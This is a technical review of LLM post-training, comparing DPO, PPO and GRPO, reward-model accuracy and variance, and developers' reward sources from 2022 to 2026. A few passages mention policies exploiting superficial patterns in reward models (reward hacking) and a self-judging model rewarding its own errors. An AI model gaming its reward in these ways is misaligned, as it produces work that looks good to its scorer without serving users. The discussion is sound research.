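Ranking tests measure how well a reward model judges responses, but developers care more about what a policy writes after training. To measure that, researchers train some policies with a reward model and others with DPO, all from the same starting point. The obvious comparison, between PPO and DPO, changes three things at once. Unlike standard DPO, PPO uses a separate reward model, trains on responses that the current policy has just written, and updates the policy by reinforcement learning.

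Researchers can separate the three because the DPO loss works on any preference pair, whatever its source:

| Method | Source of labels | Responses | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | People or an AI judge | Fixed dataset | DPO loss |
| Offline DPO with a reward model | Reward model | Written once, by the starting policy | DPO loss |
| Iterative or online DPO | Reward model | Written by the policy as it trains | DPO loss |
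| PPO or GRPO | Reward model | Written by the policy as it trains | Reinforcement learning |

Reinforcement learning adds little if online DPO does as well as PPO or GRPO. If online DPO does better than offline DPO with the same reward model, training on fresh responses helps.

### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, start with a counterexample close to Song and colleagues', in which the reference model again gives the third of three responses zero probability. The only preference pair marks the first as better than the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

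$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. A policy that writes the first response 10 per cent of the time and the third 90 per cent of the time therefore minimises the loss as well as one that always writes the first. The KL penalty again rules out that policy for PPO. Here DPO can fail even when it fits the data perfectly, whereas in Song and colleagues' version it failed because of small errors in its implicit rewards.

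Real language models never give a response exactly zero probability, so Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was missing from the data. The reward model also scored missing responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect. In this experiment PPO's advantage came from the penalty, and the reward model did not generalise especially well.

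Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on the HH-RLHF conversations and scored the responses with a reward model that had not been used in training. The average score was 0.532 for the fine-tuned model, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. Iterative DPO therefore closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO without any reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged PPO's responses better than DPO's in 42 per cent of comparisons and worse in 30 per cent. Against iterative DPO, the figures were 36 and 28 per cent. The remaining comparisons were ties.

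On a safety dataset, a mismatch between the starting model and the preference pairs hurt DPO's performance. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, the trained model produced safe responses only 55.4 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8 per cent. Iterative DPO reached 99.9 per cent, about the same as PPO, although PPO's responses were more helpful.

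The largest differences were in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2 per cent of the test problems after fine-tuning, 22.4 per cent after PPO, 3.2 per cent after iterative DPO and none after DPO. But the reward came from running test cases, so these results provide no evidence about learned reward models.

PPO also needed careful tuning. On the easiest problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO lowered the success rate from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Larger batches, normalised reward signals and a slowly updated reference model raised the rate to 44.4 per cent. A comparison with a poorly tuned PPO would have made DPO look much better.

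Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison with Tulu 2 13B, an open language model. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs and its policy on the same prompts, so PPO had no extra data. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher for all five datasets, but the mean gain was only 0.7 points. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.3 points better at safety, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness.

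They also measured how much the other choices mattered:

| Change | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| 13B to 70B reward model, with PPO | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Swapping in unlabelled maths and code prompts, with PPO and the 70B reward model | 62.8 to 62.4 |

A developer with poor preference data would have gained far more from better data than from switching to PPO.

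### Fresh responses without reinforcement learning

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh responses. (They are a different group from Tang, Chen and He.) They used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter model served as the true judge and labelled all the preference pairs. The offline policies trained directly on those pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled the policy's new responses.

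On all four datasets, the best online policy beat the best offline one, and online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Online and offline training used the same loss and the same original labels, so the advantage had to come from the new responses and the preference model that labelled them.

One possible reason is that online training covers a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run and training an offline policy on the same pairs and labels in shuffled order. This hardly helped on three of the four datasets, though it nearly closed the gap on Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did not hurt performance. Data coverage, which Song and colleagues' theory emphasises, therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The policy also seems to benefit from learning on pairs close to what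 it currently writes.

Better responses did not make offline training as effective as online training. When Tang and colleagues trained a new policy on an offline dataset of responses from the finished online policies, it improved only slightly on the fine-tuned model. Offline training did benefit from responses similar to those of the starting policy.

The offline policies also ranked responses more accurately than the online policies, although they produced worse ones. Their implicit rewards ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the dataset's pairs correctly, while those of the online policies did no better than chance. The preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, but it stayed more accurate than either kind of policy. Unlike a scalar reward model, it had the advantage of taking both responses as input together.

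These were small models, with policies of 770 million parameters in the main experiments. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, provide the best recent test. At Meta, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real user prompts and used the same scalar reward model, Athene-RM-8B, for every method. For DPO, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed the pair. They varied how often the model that generated the responses was brought up to date with the policy. Two GPT-4 models judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests:

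| Method | Generator updated | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

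Offline DPO with the reward model's labels achieved a little under half of online DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval 2, and the rest came from using fresh responses. Reinforcement learning with GRPO did not consistently improve on online DPO, doing worse in three of the four combinations of benchmark and judge and better in the fourth.

The responses didn't have to come from the latest version of the model either. The semi-online policies usually did about as well as the online one. The same was true in maths, where a program checked the answers. On a 500-problem test, offline DPO scored 53.7 per cent and every other method scored between 57 and 59 per cent, including DPO with a generator updated only every 100 steps.

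Lanchantin and colleagues did not train a policy directly on human preference pairs, so their experiment doesn't measure what a reward model adds to the labels it was trained on. But training on fresh responses requires a way to score them immediately, and people cannot label thousands of responses between training steps. The scorer's quality also matters, since Lin and colleagues' iterative DPO improved more with a scalar reward than with an implicit one.

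### Recent comparisons with GRPO

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that GRPO clearly beat DPO. This seems at first to contradict Lanchantin and colleagues, who also used one reward model for every method. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B trained to answer without reasoning first. The chat column averages three benchmarks, and IFEval tests precise instructions such as "do not use commas".

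| Training | Chat average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1 | 50.5 |
| Then DPO | 19.3 | 51.4 |
| Or PPO | 25.2 | 42.0 |
| Or GRPO | 32.1 | 36.8 |

However, the DPO pairs all came from the initial model, so this was offline DPO with a reward model. GRPO's lead over it reflects both fresh responses and reinforcement learning. Judging by Lanchantin and colleagues' evidence, the fresh responses probably matter more. But fresh responses cannot explain why GRPO also beat PPO, which trained on them too, so the choice of optimiser, or how well the researchers tuned it, evidently also mattered.

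The choice of reward model made an even larger difference, because fresh responses are of little use if the reward model scores them inaccurately. With ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, GRPO's chat average was only 8.8, well below DPO's average with the stronger one.

The IFEval column shows that scores fell under stronger optimisation. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, because a model trained on general preferences has trouble detecting whether a response follows a precise rule. GRPO and PPO improved the qualities that the reward model could score accurately but made responses worse at following precise rules, while offline DPO changed both less.

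*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares training methods under matched conditions in about 240 runs. The models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers, so the runs did not test learned reward models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of GRPO, an online method, scored 58.0 per cent on this task and DPO scored 49.1. On harder maths and general benchmarks, however, all the methods scored within about half a point of one another. GRPO also had no advantage on GSM8K with a half-billion-parameter model, scoring 32.5 per cent to DPO's 34.0. Li did not run GRPO on models larger than 1.5 billion parameters.

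DPO sometimes does better than reinforcement learning. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner that guides another system through tasks succeeded 21 per cent of the time after DPO and 18 per cent after GRPO. The difference is small and the setting is unusual, but the result is a reason not to expect one method to do best everywhere. The recent experiments support training on fresh, well-scored responses much more strongly than reinforcement learning itself.

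### Prompts that nobody labelled

A reward model that generalises well should also let developers train on new prompts without collecting new preferences, as in Li, Xu and Yu's RMB-PO+. Ivison and colleagues tried this with full-sized language models, but it worked only under favourable conditions.

Ivison and colleagues trained policies on the questions from GSM8K's training set, without using the answers. This worked well with 70B reward models, and the best policy's accuracy on the test set rose from 46 to 62 per cent. With the 13B reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, training on maths prompts led to a lower score on this maths test than training on UltraFeedback's prompts. They suspect that this reward model generalised poorly to prompts unlike those in its training data.

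Mixing maths and code prompts into general training did not improve overall performance, even with a 70B reward model. The average score fell slightly for Tulu 2 and from 65.8 to 58.9 for a policy based on Llama 3 8B, whose reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. New prompts can therefore make a policy considerably worse, which is consistent with the error bounds for reward shift.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

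Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined whether this works. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished requests from real users. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four.

Scores on the benchmark predicted how well reward models did at best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. The scores predicted the results of PPO less reliably. The researchers used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. A DPO version trained on the same preference data as many of the reward models averaged 60.3. Very poor reward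 models produced poor policies, but well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, and the best was slightly better.

Other researchers found equally weak links between *RewardBench* scores and policy performance. Ivison and colleagues raised a 13B reward model's score on the original *RewardBench* from 61.0 to 79.8 by training it on more varied data, but the resulting policy got slightly worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, a higher *RewardBench* score was associated with worse results after RLHF.

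Part of the reason is a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These had been trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tulu model. The two models share a pretrained base and differ only in their later training, but the mismatch still made results much worse. Results also dropped when a reward model was trained on one collection of preference data and PPO used prompts from another. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

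This counts against the claim that reward models generalise well, because neither change looks extreme. But a matching base model isn't always necessary. Bhaskar and colleagues used a Llama-based reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, and Qwen's average chat score rose from 12.0 to 31.0. Their benchmarks used language models as judges, while many of Malik and colleagues' tasks had fixed correct answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

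### An accurate reward model with almost no learning signal

Low reward variance can also hold PPO back, even when a reward model ranks every response correctly. Suppose a policy answers a prompt in only two ways, a good response A and a bad response B, each half of the time. One reward model scores A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, while another scores them 1 and 0. Both models are 100 per cent accurate, but the first produces much lower reward variance.

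Razin and colleagues show that reward variance equals half the average squared gap between two responses drawn independently from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

Two draws differ half the time, so the variance here is a quarter of the squared gap. The variance is 0.0001 for the first reward model and 0.25 for the second.

To see the effect on training, let $p$ be the probability of A and let the policy have one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of A. The slope of the average reward with respect to that parameter is

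$$p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

The slope starts at 0.005 with the first reward model and 0.25 with the second. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no KL penalty, raising the probability of A from 50 to 90 per cent takes about 6,600 steps with the first model and about 130 with the second.

With a KL penalty, extra training steps don't solve the problem. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the first reward model multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.02/0.1}$, or about 1.22. That policy would write A only 55 per cent of the time.

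Even a wide gap can give a small slope. If the policy writes A once in 1,000 attempts, the slope under the second reward model is only about 0.001.

Multiplying the first reward model's scores by 50 would fix this simple example, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by each group's standard deviation. But scaling up the scores also magnifies any noise in them, and it doesn't help with a response that isn't in the group. A response with a one-in-1,000 chance of being sampled would appear in a group of 64 only about 6 per cent of the time.

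Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also built a reward model that ranked all responses perfectly but compressed the gaps between their scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing their variances. The table leaves out two of the intermediate mixtures.

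| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the reward model that ranked responses perfectly raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and unhelpful, so the exact values mean little.

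A reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The reward models that gave the worst training results tended to be accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the policy's own responses. This supports collecting preference pairs from the policy that the reward model will train.

Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest score, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect it. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-n results so much better than PPO results. Online DPO, as Lanchantin and colleagues ran it, also uses only the order of the scores. It would form the same pair from scores of 0.51 and 0.49 as from scores of 1 and 0.

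## What developers report using, from 2022 to 2026

The training experiments favour policies that learn from fresh, well-scored responses. Developers' technical reports show where the scores come from in practice, and some explain why the developers chose those sources. The reports are uneven evidence, because even a long one may have only a paragraph on rewards, and a report that doesn't mention DPO doesn't prove that the developer never used it. The most detailed reports also come from developers who publish their models' weights, so they reveal little about OpenAI or Anthropic.

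### Scalar reward models, before DPO and alongside it

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, before DPO was introduced, using PPO with a scalar reward model. To test whether reward models generalise to new labellers, it split its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted the new group's preferences 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labellers they were trained on. They generalised well to the new group, but the shift was small because all the labellers worked on the same project.

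Meta also used scalar reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, to train Llama 2, which it released two months after the DPO paper appeared. Meta first fine-tuned the policy on the responses that scored highest, a method called rejection sampling, and later added PPO. It gathered more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, using recent versions of the policy to write the responses. Meta said that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade when it has not seen the kind of response that the latest policy writes, so it collected new labels to keep its reward models accurate rather than relying on them to generalise.

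With Llama 3, in 2024, Meta kept the reward model but dropped reinforcement learning. The policy typically generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and Meta used the reward model to select the best one for supervised fine-tuning. It then ran DPO on human preference pairs, mostly recent ones, and repeated the cycle six times. Meta had also tried PPO, but reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. Bhaskar and colleagues later found that PPO and GRPO were also weak at following precise instructions when a general-purpose reward model supplied the scores.

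Alibaba used both approaches in Qwen2.5, later in 2024, and divided tasks between them according to what its reward model could judge. It first used DPO, with about 150,000 pairs, for maths, code and instruction following, where it could check answers by other means. It then used GRPO with a reward model that scored qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. Alibaba prioritised prompts whose sampled responses varied most in score, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance. It also warned that a reward model's benchmark score did not reliably predict how good the resulting policy would be.

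The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit developer that publishes its data and code, built its pipelines around DPO. Tulu 3, from 2024, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on pairs labelled mostly by GPT-4o, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Ai2 tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward in the last stage and found the verifiable reward worked better alone. OLMo 3, from 2025, kept the same three stages. Each of its DPO pairs contained a response from a strong language model and one from a much weaker model, so no judge had to label the pairs individually. In the final stage, a prompted language model scored chat responses, while programs checked maths, code and compliance with precise instructions.

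Ai2 reported that OLMo 3 benefited more from reinforcement learning when DPO came first. For Llama 4 in 2025, however, Meta said that heavy fine-tuning and DPO could restrict the policy's exploration during reinforcement learning, so it kept both light and put DPO last.

*Thomson* (2026), an August report on adapting frontier models for national use, supports Ai2's view. It describes a DPO stage followed by two stages of reinforcement learning. To test whether DPO had left a good starting point, the developers measured reward@k, the average of the best reward among k sampled responses. If DPO had made the policy better on average but less varied, reward@k should have stopped improving or fallen at large k, because extra samples would add little new. The DPO-trained model had the higher reward@k at every k they tested, on tasks kept out of the DPO data. This matters for the later stages because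 reinforcement learning can only reinforce good responses that the policy sometimes writes.

*Thomson* justifies the reinforcement learning stages on the grounds that they let the policy explore. The policy tries things in interactive environments and learns from the results, which takes more compute than DPO. This justification rests on fresh responses and feedback, and it would apply equally if a program supplied the reward instead of a reward model.

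### Verifiable rewards in maths, code and agent tasks

In 2025, DeepSeek rejected learned reward models for training reasoning. It rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental precursor to R1, only for correct answers and proper formatting. DeepSeek explained that neural reward models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes resources and complicates the pipeline. It still used reward models to train R1 for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

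Alibaba made a similar division in Qwen3 a few months later. One stage of reinforcement learning used about 4,000 problems with checkable answers. A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and used three sources of reward: rules, a language model that compared the response with a reference answer, and, for tasks with no reference answer, a scalar reward model trained on human preferences. Alibaba did not describe a DPO stage.

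NVIDIA rearranged these parts between its 2026 reports. In April, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described RLVR as the first and main stage, followed by a separate stage for software engineering, because its long tasks would have slowed down the rest. RLHF came last, to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. In June, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a single RLVR stage that covered chat and safety as well as maths, code and tool use. By October, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA was running RLVR and RLHF at the same time. Each sample goes to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the environment it comes from. Competitive programming problems, for example, go to a verifier that compiles and tests each C++ program.

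NVIDIA pointed out an advantage of joint training in April, when it mixed its verifiable tasks. If every update reflects the whole range of tasks, the policy is less likely to get worse at one while it improves at another. NVIDIA still kept RLHF separate at that time, but had stopped doing so by October.

Developers often use the term "verifiable rewards" loosely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* applies it to chat, which has no unit test. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a reasoning stage in which judge models or other evaluation systems mark answers to problems in maths, science, code and tool use as right or wrong. StepFun, a Chinese developer, found in tests of 450 training steps that using a language model to check science and maths answers produced a policy about 2 per cent better than using a rule-based answer matcher, which can reject a correct answer because of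 its notation. Judge models and checkers like these are learned, but their task is much easier than that of a preference-trained reward model, because they mostly compare an answer with one already known to be right.

*K2-Horizon* (November 2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. For that model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning, and one for following instructions and declining to answer when appropriate. Each specialist acted in an environment such as a sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The report describes no stage of the pipeline that uses a preference-trained reward model.

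*K2-Horizon* does report using preference pairs, to correct a fault that long agent training caused: the models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters became prone to repeating themselves in loops. The developers collected examples from the models' own outputs, turned them into pairs and ran a short stage of Final Token Preference Optimization, a direct method. A direct method suits this fault well because the bad behaviour is easy to recognise, the developers can gather as many examples as they need, and they don't need a model to score other behaviour.

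### From scalar to generative judges

Developers have changed the type of judge they use for the many tasks that no program can check. *GLM-5* gives the clearest account of why a developer might want several types at once. Its last reinforcement learning stage uses three kinds of reward to pursue three aims: freedom from basic errors, emotional intelligence, and quality specific to each kind of task, from translation to role-play. One kind comes from an outcome reward model, which scores the finished response as an ordinary scalar reward model does.

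| Reward | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Limited to what a fixed rule can express |
| Outcome reward models | Little noise, efficient training | The policy can exploit superficial patterns |
| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit | Noisier judgements |

Zhipu AI uses "variance" for the noise, meaning the spread of scores across repeated judgements of the same response, which only hinders training. The reward variance that training needs is the spread of scores across different responses. *RMGAP* found a related problem, inconsistency in prompted judges.

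*GLM-5* reports that training on model-written responses alone tends to produce wordy and formulaic text. Its developers already used three kinds of reward, but they did not trust optimisation to produce good style, so they added responses by human experts as examples. They used these demonstrations, instead of more comparisons, to fill a gap in what the reward models can judge.

StepFun uses only generative reward models for tasks without a checkable answer. For its model Step 3.5 Flash, the judge reasons about a new response and a fixed reference response, then outputs a confidence score for how likely the new one is to win. StepFun converts this score into a win rate with the Bradley-Terry formula and uses the win rate as the reward. Because the reference stays the same, the win rates of different responses to a prompt are comparable, and each response needs only one comparison. *RRC*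 objected to this type of reward, arguing that a judge that reasons first usually ends up nearly certain, so its probabilities carry little information. StepFun trains the confidence score with a loss like that of a scalar reward model, which may make the scores less extreme.

StepFun also addresses several weaknesses that earlier research had found in judges. It subtracts from the confidence score when a response is too long, and sets the reward to zero for invented citations, overconfident claims and mixed languages. During the judge's training, a second model lowers the reward whenever a correct verdict rests on faulty reasoning. In a 200-step test, this last measure improved the policy by 0.5 to 3 per cent on every benchmark. The gain is modest, but it supports the suspicion that training on verdicts alone teaches judges to use shortcuts.

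Other developers have stopped using a separate judge. For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI combined verifiable rewards with what it calls a self-critique rubric reward. The model writes several responses to a general prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics state core values, and human annotators wrote others for particular prompts. The critic can set the weight of most rubrics. Moonshot first taught the model to judge by fine-tuning it on public and in-house preference data, so human preferences still enter the process, but only at the start.

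Moonshot also keeps training the critic in *Kimi K2* during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest responses to problems with verifiable answers, where the critic's judgements can be checked. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgement on subjective tasks too, and to keep its standards up to date as the policy changes. The approach relies on the critic generalising from tasks that a program can check to tasks that no program can. Research on transfer gives this mixed support, since Su and colleagues' maths training helped a judge with code but not with safety.

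*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that hard-to-verify tasks have traditionally required many human annotations to train a scalar reward model, and that DeepSeek no longer uses such models. DeepSeek had already used a generative reward model with rubrics for the previous version, V3.2. In V4, the policy itself is the generative reward model. DeepSeek trains the same network by reinforcement learning both to write responses and to judge them, so that it can use what it learns about reasoning for both tasks.

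DeepSeek claims two benefits, more robust scores and better performance with only a small and varied set of human annotations, but gives no measurements for either. It attributes the second to the model's ability to use its own logic to generalise across complex tasks. Both claims are plausible given the ranking experiments, in which large general-purpose judges did well on long research reports on which scalar models did poorly. But when the same network is both policy and judge, it may write a false statement and then reward it because of the same error. A separately trained judge has at least a chance of scoring the statement down.

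All three of these developers use rubrics somewhere in training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual rubric reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $c_k$ is one of $K$ criteria for the prompt, $w_k$ is its weight, and $s$ is the score a judge gives the response on that criterion. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives a weight of 0.7 to mentioning a drug interaction and 0.3 to advising a visit to the doctor. A response that mentions only the drug interaction earns 0.7. The same score from a scalar reward model would not show what was missing.

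Shan and Shao give three reasons for preferring rubrics to ordinary scalar rewards. People can read the criteria, developers can adjust them to enforce a particular value or safety rule, and a system can generate new criteria as the policy improves. None of these reasons is that rubrics rank unfamiliar responses more accurately. Yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but miss detail that a written critique would capture, though a critique is hard to turn into a number. For research reports, StepFun tried adding "partially satisfied" as a third option and found that this category often disagreed with what experts preferred. It now converts every judgement into one of two values, and reports that the policy learns faster as a result.

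Rubrics and direct methods also overlap, because a rubric replaces the scalar model's way of judging responses but doesn't determine how the policy learns from the judgement. A developer can use a rubric to decide which of two responses is better and then train on the pair with DPO. Shan and Shao list several methods that do this.

NVIDIA's RLHF has moved in the same direction. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a model small enough for a personal computer, NVIDIA used a generative reward model from the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. It had trained this reward model with a penalty on the length of its reasoning, because long reasoning about every response slows reinforcement learning. Using one model's reward model to train another model goes against Malik and colleagues' advice for scalar reward models. NVIDIA did not report a comparison with a reward model made from Bolt itself,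 so it is unclear whether generative reward models avoid the problem behind that advice.

### On-policy distillation

Many pipelines from 2026 train several specialist models and then combine them into one. On-policy distillation, which Su and colleagues used to combine specialist judges, has become a common way to do this. The final model (the student) writes the responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist (the teacher). An alternative is to use reinforcement learning on all the tasks at once, but each kind of task needs its own rewards, and progress on one can undo progress on another.

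*DeepSeek-V4* states the objective as a weighted sum over $N$ specialists:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the student and $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist. The KL divergence is an average over the student's own responses, so the student gets feedback on the mistakes it makes. In ordinary distillation, the student copies text that the teacher wrote, so those mistakes never come up in training. Online and offline DPO differ in the same way.

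In *GLM-5*, the same idea appears as a small change to GRPO. The developers replace the usual comparison within a group of responses by the log-ratio of two probabilities for each token:

$$\hat{A} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token})}{\pi(\text{token})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the value is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.05, the value is about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. The teacher provides this signal for every token, so the developers need only one response to each prompt, compared with 32 in their reasoning stage.

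No reward model runs during this stage, but the judgements of earlier reward models still shape it. The formula for the best policy that underlies DPO makes the connection exact in an ideal case. Suppose that a specialist has fully optimised a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Its probabilities are then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and substituting this into the KL divergence gives

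$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E) \;=\; \text{average reward of } \pi \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \beta \log Z$$

The last term does not depend on the student, so making the student resemble the specialist maximises the same objective as RLHF with the specialist's reward model. The specialist's probabilities serve as an implicit reward, and if the original reward model favoured something worthless, the student learns to favour it too. Real specialists only approximate this ideal. *GLM-5*, for example, removed the KL penalty from its reasoning stage to speed up progress, which is safer when the reward comes from checking answers rather than from a preference model.

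Developers use on-policy distillation in slightly different places:

- In *DeepSeek-V4*, it replaces the stage of V3.2 that ran reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek trains specialists for maths, coding, agent work, instruction following and other areas, and now uses rewards only in training them.
- In *GLM-5*, it is a final repair. Reasoning, agent and general training follow one another, each stage erodes some earlier skills, and checkpoints from the earlier stages act as teachers to restore them.
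- Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, four for different kinds of coding and search work and one for general use, which on-policy distillation then combines into one model.
- The smallest model in *K2-Horizon*, with 0.9 billion parameters, learns from several teachers at once. For the largest, the developers instead merge the specialists' weights directly, which takes a few minutes and keeps most of what each specialist gained.

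The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), on Moonshot's newer model, mentions reinforcement learning across general, agent and coding tasks but does not identify the source of the rewards. The research notes *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, list nine specialists, divided by domain and by how long they reason, and a distillation stage with several teachers.

Alibaba's Qwen3 report contains some of the best evidence for on-policy distillation. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent, while on-policy distillation from a larger model raised it to 74.4 per cent with about a tenth of the computing time. The comparison favours distillation because it leaves out the computing time needed to train the larger model, but a developer that already has strong specialist models has already done that training.

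StepFun is an exception. It also trains specialists, but it then fine-tunes a single model on their responses after filtering out the bad ones, which is ordinary distillation. It trains that combined model further with reinforcement learning, so it uses its generative judge until the end of training.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

Google has published enough to classify some of its models, and they fit the same pattern as those from developers of open models. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists reward modelling as a main part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and describes a growing emphasis on verifiable rewards and generative rewards from models. For the open model Gemma 3, also from 2025, Google combined distillation with three sources of reward: averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code,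 and known answers to maths problems.

OpenAI has described individual components of its training. Its 2023 GPT-4 report mentions RLHF and extra rewards from GPT-4 itself, which classified responses according to a written rubric. Shan and Shao cite two later OpenAI methods as forerunners of rubric training. Rule Based Rewards turned written rules about safe behaviour directly into rewards, and Deliberative Alignment used a fixed set of written principles. When it introduced GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI described a safety method that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so that a response must do well on both. All of these methods involve learned judges. They mostly concern safety, and they do not show what rewards OpenAI uses for ordinary helpfulness or whether it also has a DPO stage. OpenAI does offer DPO to customers who want to fine-tune its models, which is evidence that customers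 want it but does not show whether OpenAI uses it for its own training.

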